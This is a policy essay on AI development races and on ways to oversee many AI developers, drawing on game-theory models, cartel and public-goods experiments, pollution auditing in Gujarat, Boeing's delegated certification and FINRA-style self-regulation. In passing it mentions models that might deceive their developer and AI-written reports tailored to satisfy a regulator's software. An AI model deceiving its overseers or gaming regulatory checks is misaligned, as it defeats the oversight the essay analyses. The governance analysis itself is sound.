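The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), replaces the monthly market with a single prize. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

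Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters relative to cutting precautions. If μ is 5, the most capable possible team's advantage over the weakest is five times what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. When μ is large, capability decides the race and cutting precautions helps little.

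Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, so the cut becomes more tempting as more teams join. At equilibrium, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where μ is the range of possible capability and e is how much a team minds a rival winning. The risk is zero once μ is at least en.

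They also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability (private information) and when all teams know each other's (public information). The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
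| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

With public information, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team. The average lead is a third of μ with two teams but only a sixth with five, so extra teams always add to the danger. With private information, extra teams reduce the risk if capability matters enough, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Extra teams make no difference when nobody knows any capabilities and μ is at least en for the larger group, because everyone then chooses full safety.

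AI developers publish test scores and sell access to their models, so their situation is probably closest to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, in which extra teams do the most consistent harm. Developers know less about each other's unreleased models.

The model also suggests that a race becomes more dangerous when developers know one another's capabilities. But to keep a standard, they need to know about one another's precautions. An evaluator could in principle report whether a developer had followed the rules without revealing how capable its next model was. This would be harder under the "common limits" that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, because those limits depend on pretraining loss, which is a rough measure of capability.

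### Later race models and experiments

In the version without information, the risk depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the enmity exactly offsets doubling the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to cover firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing should be less painful if some of the money goes to the losers or to causes they care about.

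*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single contest with a race over many rounds. In each round, the teams divide a fixed income from their products in proportion to their speed. A team that develops unsafely moves faster, but if others find out, it earns nothing that round. Monitoring can therefore change the result of the race.

If total income is fixed, adding teams can also make safe development unprofitable for everyone, even if nobody cheats. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round and precautions cost each team 1. If all n teams are safe, each earns 4/n − 1, which is 1 with two teams, zero with four and −0.2 with five. AI revenue has grown quickly, so this is less of a worry while new developers enlarge the market instead of just dividing it.

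In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people play a race like this. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more right away, but it made the winner more likely to suffer a setback. A player who always chose it faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players behaved no more safely at 90% than at 60%. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These last two findings come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned.

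If developers also copy an unsafe rival, one lapse could spread, and a larger group is more likely to have one. If each of twenty developers has an independent 5% chance of a lapse in a given month, the chance of at least one lapse is 64%. But an experiment on pairs can't show whether anyone would copy one careless developer while eighteen others stayed careful.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models compete in races of two to five players. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. This is weak evidence about companies, because the models could often recite the rules but had trouble tracking the race and calculating expected payoffs.

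### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Governments have a similar problem when they try to protect a shared environment, since no court can force a country to stay in a treaty. In one of the models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

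The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published an example with ten identical countries that can each pay to cut pollution. Without a treaty, each country makes a small cut and earns 3,800. If all ten join a treaty, each cuts ten times as much and earns 20,000. But a country that left would earn 32,600, because the other nine would still be making large cuts. The remaining members could only punish it by cutting slightly less themselves, which is too weak to stop it from leaving.

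Members gain by leaving until only three remain. Each member then earns 4,600, while each of the seven outsiders earns 6,200. An outsider that joined would earn only 5,600. In this version of the model, the stable treaty has three members whenever there are more than three countries. The next table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation this treaty achieves.

| Countries | Members of the stable treaty | Share of the possible gain achieved |
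|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% |

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty can have anywhere from no members to every country. But when many countries share a problem, a treaty that nearly all of them join is stable only if full cooperation would have gained them little over acting alone. Self-enforcing treaties with many possible members therefore tend either to have few members or to require little beyond what members would do anyway. The voluntary promises that AI companies have signed also seem to require little, though the companies may have had other reasons for avoiding stricter ones.

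AI developers differ from these countries in that others can refuse to do business with them. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warned that severe ones might lack credibility and legitimacy. The EU already requires AI developers to comply with its law in order to sell in its market.

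Barrett preferred to split the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. AI developers could similarly make one agreement on reporting incidents, another on biological-weapons tests and a third on slowing development. The first two might survive if the third collapsed.

### Laboratory markets and real cartels

Economists have measured how group size affects cooperation by studying firms that try to keep prices high. As with a safety standard, every firm gains if all show restraint, but each is tempted to cheat. The two differ in their effects, since price-fixing hurts customers and a safety standard is meant to protect people.

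In a 2004 paper, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had people run imaginary firms in markets of two to five firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and all of them could earn more if they all produced less. Pairs sometimes held back production. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that each pursue their own profit. Groups of four or five never held back, and some produced more than the theory predicts.

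Later experiments mostly show the same pattern. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one experiment found more collusion with four firms than with six, and the most with two. Practice doesn't seem to help larger groups keep colluding. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, but none of the groups of four did so permanently.

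These results suggest that cooperation could become difficult well before there are twenty developers, and about seven are already at the frontier. But the firms in these experiments couldn't talk to each other. In a 2012 experiment with two to eight firms, Miguel Fonseca and Normann found that talking raised profits in groups of every size and helped medium-sized groups most. AI developers can discuss safety openly, within the limits of antitrust law.

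The evidence from real cartels is less clear. Connor (2011) found that the median cartel lasted 57 months, so many groups of firms can cooperate for years even though their agreement is illegal and no court will enforce it. In a 1970 study of American cases, Richard Posner found that 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. There were only 28 larger cartels, so the difference could easily be chance, but the data don't support the idea that large cartels collapse sooner.

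These figures cover only discovered cartels. They leave out large groups that never managed to agree and pairs of firms that kept prices high without needing to meet. The large cartels that did form may have had unusual advantages. Connor found that cartels with support from a third party had 15.5 members on average, compared with 4.7 for those with no known third party. A third party, such as a trade association, can collect sales figures and tell members whether the others are cheating. An independent evaluator could similarly tell AI developers whether the others are keeping to a safety standard.

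*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) tested what makes international cartels last. Changes in individual firms' discount rates had a significant effect on how long cartels lasted, as the repeated-game model predicts, but market interest rates did not. An AI developer that is running out of money might therefore abandon a standard even while its rivals remain patient.

Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. In the simple model, the threat of retaliation deters cheating, so nobody has to carry it out. Retaliation may therefore be a sign that a cartel is already failing. Cartels that had planned how to compensate members when demand changed were less likely to break up. For a safety standard, the equivalent might be to decide in advance what happens when one developer's model fails a test and its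 rivals stand to take its customers.

### Larger groups that contributed more

The best-known experimental evidence against Olson comes from a study of groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) describes how, in each of ten rounds, each student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned the student one cent. In the main experiments, a token in the group account earned every member, including that student, either 0.3 or 0.75 cents. Everyone would earn the most if all the tokens went to the group, but each student earned more by keeping their own. Most students received extra course credit instead of the money.

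At 0.3 cents, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 cents, group size made no clear difference. Three groups of 40 that played for cash at 0.3 cents also contributed a lot, so paying students in course credit doesn't seem to explain the large groups' generosity.

This result depends on holding each member's return per token constant. If every member receives 0.3 cents for each token contributed, a token produces 1.2 cents in total for a group of four and 30 cents for a group of 100. If everyone contributed everything instead of nothing, each member would gain 10 cents a round in the small group and $14.50 in the large one. The earlier *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew.

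If an AI safety standard prevents a catastrophe that would harm every developer, each one's benefit need not shrink when another joins. But if it protects the industry's sales, more developers have to share the same benefit, as in Olson's argument.

Wang and Zudenkova (2014) modelled a group whose members sometimes can't contribute for a while, and found that adding members encourages cooperation in relatively small groups but discourages it in relatively large ones.

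The experiments are less encouraging about catastrophic risk. In the groups of 100, more than a third of the students contributed nothing by the last round. The others' contributions still helped because the benefit depended on the total. But if any one developer can cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the least careful developer. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied this kind of problem by paying people according to the lowest effort anyone in their group chose. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort soon fell to the minimum allowed, while most pairs that stayed together reached the maximum. Nobody could gain by choosing less effort than the rest of the group, so the large groups failed because people lacked confidence in each other, not because they were free riding.

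### How trust and reputation change the incentives

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in July 2026, because any company that slowed down alone would risk losing. But Axios also reported Sam Altman saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A company may therefore pause alone after a frightening enough incident, at least for a while.

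Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that the incentives can change. The three authors, all then at OpenAI, named five things that make a developer more likely to cooperate:

- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- It gains more when everyone cooperates.
- It loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains less by cheating on those who cooperate.
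- It loses more if everyone cheats.

Suppose two developers each gain $10 million if both keep a standard and nothing if both cheat. If only one keeps it, that developer loses $5 million and the other gains $12 million. Each then does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if customers, courts or regulators cut the gain from cheating alone by $6 million, to $6 million, a developer does better to keep the standard as long as it thinks the other is at least 56% likely to keep it too. Keeping the standard then depends on trust, which the developers can build by letting others see what they do.

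Askell and colleagues think such pressures explain why drug companies don't generally race to sell unsafe medicines, even though they also gain by being first. They note that being second can be an advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Repeated dealings also help, because a developer can build a reputation for keeping its promises. Some forgiveness helps prevent one misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust.

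They concede that their model is too simple. Real companies can cooperate partly, break a rule by accident or disagree about whether anyone has broken it. Their example also has only two developers. If one developer's cheating would ruin the standard, each developer has reason to keep it only if it believes all the others will. In the example with the lower reward for cheating, if developers decide independently, each would have to think every rival at least 86% likely to keep the standard in a group of five, and at least 97% likely in a group of twenty.

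A standard that can survive some cheating requires less trust. If the group of twenty could tolerate two cheats, the required figure would fall to about 87%, nearly the same as for five developers who can't tolerate any. A shared reporting duty could probably survive two cheats, but a pause in development might not survive even one if the cheat was close to the frontier.

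## Ways to oversee many developers without examining each one

Developers are more likely to keep a standard if someone checks that their rivals keep it too, but stationing a permanent team of six at each of 40 developers would take 240 people. A regulator can manage with far fewer if it closely examines only the most capable developers, collects information from developers' suppliers, relies on paid auditors, or supervises an oversight body that the industry runs. Regulators in other industries have tried versions of all four, with mixed results.

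### Full examinations for a few developers

In a tiered system, the regulator examines a few developers fully and gives the rest simple duties, such as filing a short safety report each year. If the regulator assigns a permanent team of six to each of the seven most capable of 40 developers, and spends a quarter of a staff-year reviewing each of the others, it needs about 50 people. Assigning a team to every developer would take 240.

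The EU and California already impose extra duties on some of the developers they cover. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes compute thresholds as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold has to assess its model's risks thoroughly, and the results determine whether it has further duties. A developer whose large model turns out to be harmless can therefore avoid the strictest tier. But the filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody assesses them.

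Research on American banks and Indian factories supports concentrating on a few firms, since supervision did the most good at banks already in trouble and inspections worked best when the regulator chose the plants. But those regulators were looking for badly run firms, while AI tiers are based mostly on model size. A careless developer just below the size threshold would be overseen as lightly as a careful one. The regulator could partly address this with spot checks. If it picked three of the 33 lower-tier developers at random each year and sent six people to each for four months, it would need six more staff.

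A firm can also outgrow its tier before the regulator responds. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, after the Federal Reserve had relaxed its rules for banks of that size, and it collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that the lighter rules and a less assertive style of supervision had hindered supervisors. They had taken too long to recognise how serious the bank's problems were as it grew. An AI developer could move from the lower tier to the frontier with a single training run, so a regulator that reviews developers once a year might notice too late.

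### Broad principles or specific rules

A regulator also has to decide how precise each duty should be. It could set a principle, such as requiring models to be "safe and secure", or a rule, such as requiring developers to run a particular test in a particular way. Schuett and colleagues explain that rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but go out of date and encourage developers to tick boxes. Principles adapt better to new risks but cost more to enforce, because someone has to judge whether each developer's methods are good enough.

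For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently hiring more expert staff. The mix should then shift towards rules as people learn which precautions work. They base this on seven assumptions, including that the risks are changing fast, that regulators know too little to write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They say more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

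A growing number of developers weakens some of these assumptions. A start-up with 30 employees can't cope with a vague duty as easily as Google can, and it is less likely to invent a better safety practice when the rules allow it. Having more developers also changes enforcement costs. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out that a rule takes more work to write and a broad standard takes more work to apply, so rules make more sense when the law covers many similar cases.

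Suppose a principle takes 100 staff-days a year to maintain and 60 days per developer to enforce. A rule takes 600 days to maintain, because experts have to keep updating it, but only 10 days per developer to enforce.

| Developers | Principle (staff-days a year) | Rule (staff-days a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 650 |
| 10 | 700 | 700 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 6,100 | 1,600 |

With more than ten developers, the rule takes less work than examining each one. If the technology changed so fast that the rule took twice as much work to maintain, that threshold would rise to 22. Neither calculation includes the harm from a rule that is easy to enforce but tests for the wrong thing.

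Tiers let a regulator use both principles and rules. It could apply principles to the seven developers whose models present new risks, since it has people there who can judge the answers, and apply rules to everyone else. Lower-tier models mostly have abilities that frontier models had a year or two earlier, so by then the regulator should know better which tests to require.

### Reports from chip makers and cloud companies

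Tiers don't help with developers the regulator doesn't know about. To find them, the regulator could require companies that sell or rent out computing power to report their largest customers. A few suppliers would then provide information about many developers, including any that hadn't reported themselves.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this kind of oversight could develop. Companies would first notify the government of any large data centres, large training runs and large jobs for foreign customers. Later, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the biggest data centres use their chips. One proposal is to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic puzzle, because a chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Finally, inspectors would visit data centres to check whether their chips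 matched the reports. A developer that refused to cooperate could lose access to advanced chips, a much faster penalty than a fine.

The supply chain for AI chips is very concentrated. Belfield notes that the goods under international nuclear export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the fast memory these chips need. The market for renting chips through the cloud is less concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding a little over 60% of the cloud market in 2025. China is also building a separate supply chain around Huawei, which wouldn't report to an American or European regulator.

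The suppliers with the fewest competitors know the least about training. ASML knows who buys its machines and Nvidia knows who buys its chips, but neither can tell whether someone is using the chips to train a model. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer is training a new model or running an existing one.

A cloud company could notice the largest training runs because they need so many chips, but smaller runs are harder to distinguish from ordinary work. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, and few customers rent that many. A run of 10²³ operations, enough to modify a large open-weight model substantially, would take only 29 chips for 100 days, and thousands of customers rent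 that many for ordinary work. Someone could retrain a small model for a few hundred dollars by renting one chip for a short time. A person who only downloads and uses an open-weight model doesn't do any training.

Belfield acknowledges that the approach would be much less useful if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Algorithms have already improved to some extent, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers can also avoid renting. Google trains on its own chips in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would also be reporting on customers that compete with them.

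There is little direct evidence from AI. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required American companies to report large computing clusters and training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The closest long-running example is the requirement that US banks report transactions that look like money laundering. Banks filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because they risk a penalty for reporting too little but not for reporting too much. A compute threshold would produce far fewer reports, since cloud companies would only have to count chips, not judge whether a customer seemed suspicious.

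Supplier reports are a good way to discover an unknown developer with a large training run. The regulator can't learn from them whether that developer is careful, so someone still has to examine it.

### Paying outside auditors

Auditors paid by the developers can do the examining, which saves the regulator staff time and public money. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may go easy on the client. Another experiment in Gujarat measured how serious this problem was and how much of it better incentives could fix.

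Gujarat's pollution regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator pollution readings. Auditors could in theory lose their certification for false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

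The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, got a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

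Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of these were just below the limit. The new system reduced false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones doesn't explain the improvement. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

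The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence didn't come from a randomized comparison. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get much less than an 80% improvement.

The regulator saves staff time by repeating only a sample of the auditors' reviews. In the earlier inspection example, a regulator with 2,000 staff-days could review 20 releases a year, which covered every release from ten developers. If auditors reviewed every release and the regulator repeated one in five of those reviews, the same staff could oversee 100 releases a year from 50 developers.

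AI audits would be harder to check than chimney measurements. If two engineers get very different readings from the same chimney, that suggests one of them is wrong or dishonest. But two AI evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, or agree and both be wrong because they used the same poor test. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, so it would do little if only METR and one or two others could do a particular examination.

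AI companies have proposed different ways to choose auditors. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic suggests assigning them at random. Under Google's plan, developers would hire their own, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

### What happened when Boeing checked its own planes

Aviation regulators go further and let manufacturers' own employees do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain engineers at companies such as Boeing to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that without this delegation, the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

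Airliners became extremely safe under this system, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. A fault in a single sensor could make the plane's new flight-control software repeatedly push its nose down. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, a US House committee reported that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew that a pilot had reacted dangerously slowly to the software in a simulator test, but hadn't told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus at the time.

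The FAA had also lost track of what it was delegating. Key officials didn't know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it delegated the testing of a model and the developer then gave the model new tools or trained it further.

After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve individual representatives instead of leaving the choice to Boeing, and the FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume these inspections in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors do them in the other weeks, so the agency can compare the results, much as the repeat visits made possible in Gujarat.

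Like Boeing's representatives, the members of a developer's own safety team know the product best but depend on the company for their jobs. Embedded evaluators have similar access but work for someone else, so the developer can't fire them for reporting bad news, although it may be able to end the arrangement.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that a government license competing private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would decide what results these regulators must achieve, such as an acceptable level of some risk, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would write their own detailed rules and invent their own tests. The government would check their results and could take away their licences.

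If five private regulators oversaw 100 developers, the government would supervise five organisations instead of 100. The regulators could also pay higher salaries than a government can, and they would have a commercial reason to find cheaper and better ways to test models.

But developers would choose their own regulator, so a lenient one could attract the most customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep regulators from becoming lenient. Gujarat's auditors formally faced a similar threat, but it did little good until someone else started repeating their readings to check them.

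The government may also be unable to tell which private regulators are good. Suppose the developers under a careless regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a careful one have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless regulator would have a 90% chance of having had no catastrophes. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods as well as their results, which would require experts of its own.

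In a 2023 mathematical model, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han found that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe developers could backfire, partly because developers adapt to how closely regulators check them. The researchers recommend that the government pay private regulators routinely and withhold the money when one misses something it should have caught.

### How the brokerage industry regulates itself

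In a self-regulatory organisation, the industry pays for a single examiner. The best-known example is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is the model for several AI proposals. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) says that it oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people at no cost to taxpayers. Of its $1.66 billion in operating revenue in 2025, 60% came from regulatory fees paid by member firms, 23% from charges for services such as qualification exams, and the rest from contracts, many of them with stock exchanges.

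FINRA examines only some of its member firms each year. In 2025 it conducted 970 examinations of firms it selected by risk, enough to cover at most 30% of its members. It also had more than 6,500 investigations and examinations prompted by a specific concern. Its expenses came to about $540,000 per firm, although these include monitoring the stock market and administering qualification exams. Self-regulation shifts the cost of oversight to the industry, but that cost remains substantial.

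The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's proposed rules and can reject them. *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The SEC also re-examines some of the firms that FINRA has examined, to find what FINRA missed. SEC officials told the GAO that limited resources affect how many reviews they do, so a public regulator can be overstretched even when it supervises only one main organisation.

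FINRA's record is mixed. In 2025, it barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm. It reported 431 disciplinary actions that year, down from more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). But fines and repayments totaled $154 million, 77% more than in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Fewer cases could mean that firms behave better, that FINRA is concentrating on serious cases, or that it is enforcing less.

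Research by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru is more informative about behaviour. Using FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015, they found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. These advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records, but it left many known offenders in business.

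FINRA's predecessor, NASD, failed more seriously. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profits high at customers' expense. The SEC found in 1996 that NASD hadn't investigated properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The settlement required strong public representation on NASD's board. FINRA's board now has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive.

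In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports FINRA's argument that the old conflict ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006 and that industry members bring expertise. FINRA may be right, but its request also shows that a safeguard in a self-regulator's original design can be challenged decades later, when few people remember the scandal that prompted it.

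The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares the results with other companies' chief executives. The companies took the institute seriously because another accident could have closed all their plants, and because a public regulator could still shut down a plant that ignored the institute. AI developers might feel similarly threatened by a rival's disaster, but unlike most power companies at the time, they compete for the same customers.

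### Google's proposal and its critics

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, modeled on FINRA. A federal department would supervise it and could overrule it. The industry would pay for it, so it could offer market salaries, and some staff would have clearance to read classified information. Its board would mix industry representatives with independent directors, though Google doesn't say which would have the majority. Any company that had built a frontier model would join. At first, a frontier model would be one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Once experts could agree on a test of dangerous abilities, that test would replace the compute threshold.

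The checks would start fairly light. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed that framework. The auditor would work from a standard set of documents. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would declare that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once the FARO had approved suitable tests.

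An audit of this kind could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but not one that had promised too little. It lacks the Gujarat reform's random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, but the FARO could easily add the first two because it would already be collecting money from every developer.

Critics of industry self-regulation mostly object to relying on it too much. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but argues that they can't replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but warns that it would be an obvious target for spies because it would hold secrets from every leading developer. It adds that allied governments might not trust an American body funded by American companies. The paper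 proposes using only non-industry money to write the standards and having companies pay for shared testing equipment instead.

A self-regulator would also need legal power over its members. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts them out of business. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned would have no government backing, so it couldn't put an AI developer out of business by expelling it. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether the Constitution would allow such a body more power. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't use that much government power unsupervised.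 An AI body might therefore need a public regulator's approval before it could stop a release.

Self-regulation may work better in a larger industry. No single broker dominates FINRA's 3,200 members, but in a body of seven frontier developers, rivals would judge each other's products, and any one of them could threaten to withdraw a seventh of the funding. With 100 members, each would have less influence, though the largest could still dominate if votes or fees depended on size.

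### Comparing the methods for 5, 20 and 100 developers

The next table estimates how many full-time staff each method needs. It assumes that a full examination takes six people all year and a short review takes one person three months. Under the tiered method, at most seven developers get full examinations. If private auditors do the work, the public regulator repeats a fifth of it and needs five more people to assign and pay the auditors. Ten public staff supervise a self-regulator, whatever its size.

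| Method | 5 developers | 20 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator fully examines everyone | 30 public | 120 public | 600 public |
| Regulator uses tiers | 30 public | 45 public | 65 public |
| Auditors fully examine everyone | 11 public, 30 private | 29 public, 120 private | 125 public, 600 private |
| Auditors use tiers | 11 public, 30 private | 14 public, 45 private | 18 public, 65 private |
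| Self-regulator uses tiers | 10 public, 30 private | 10 public, 45 private | 10 public, 65 private |

With five developers, tiers save nothing, because all five are likely to need a full examination. Using auditors and self-regulators reduces the public payroll but not the total number of experts needed. With 100 developers, tiers save far more than changing who does the examining. The table omits supplier reports because they are used to find developers, not examine them. These reports become more useful as the industry grows and the regulator is less likely to know every developer.

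Common reporting formats could save more time. FINRA processes about 885 billion market events on an average day, which is possible only because computers can read the data. If AI developers reported their tests and incidents in a standard form, software could flag missing answers and unusual results, and AI models could read the longer documents and compare them with earlier ones. If this halved the time for a short review, the tiered system would save about 12 of 65 staff with 100 developers, fewer than 2 of 45 with 20, and none with five.

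AI could also help with full examinations, for example by searching records of a model's behaviour for signs of deception. If it cut that work by a quarter, the regulator would need about 10 fewer staff, whether it oversaw 20 developers or 100. But the regulator would probably have to use a model from one of the companies it was examining, and that model might miss the same problems as the developer's own tests. Developers could also use AI to write reports that satisfied the regulator's software, so people would still need to check a random sample.

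The savings from tiers depend on most developers staying well behind the frontier. If 20 of the 100 needed full examinations instead of seven, the regulator would need 140 staff instead of 65.

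## Whether fewer developers would be safer

If developers are harder to oversee and coordinate in large numbers, one response is to have fewer of them. The simplest argument for this is that each additional developer adds another chance of a serious failure. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of one each year. The chance that n developers all avoid a serious failure that year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 10% with 5 developers and 64% with 50.

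Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | 5 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% risk | 10% | 64% |
| Each has a 1% risk of its own, plus a 1% risk that a shared method fails everywhere | 6% | 40% |
| The whole 2% risk comes from a shared method | 2% | 2% |
| The five largest have a 2% risk and any others 0.1% | 10% | 14% |
| Each has a 2% risk in the smaller industry and 4% in the larger one | 10% | 87% |

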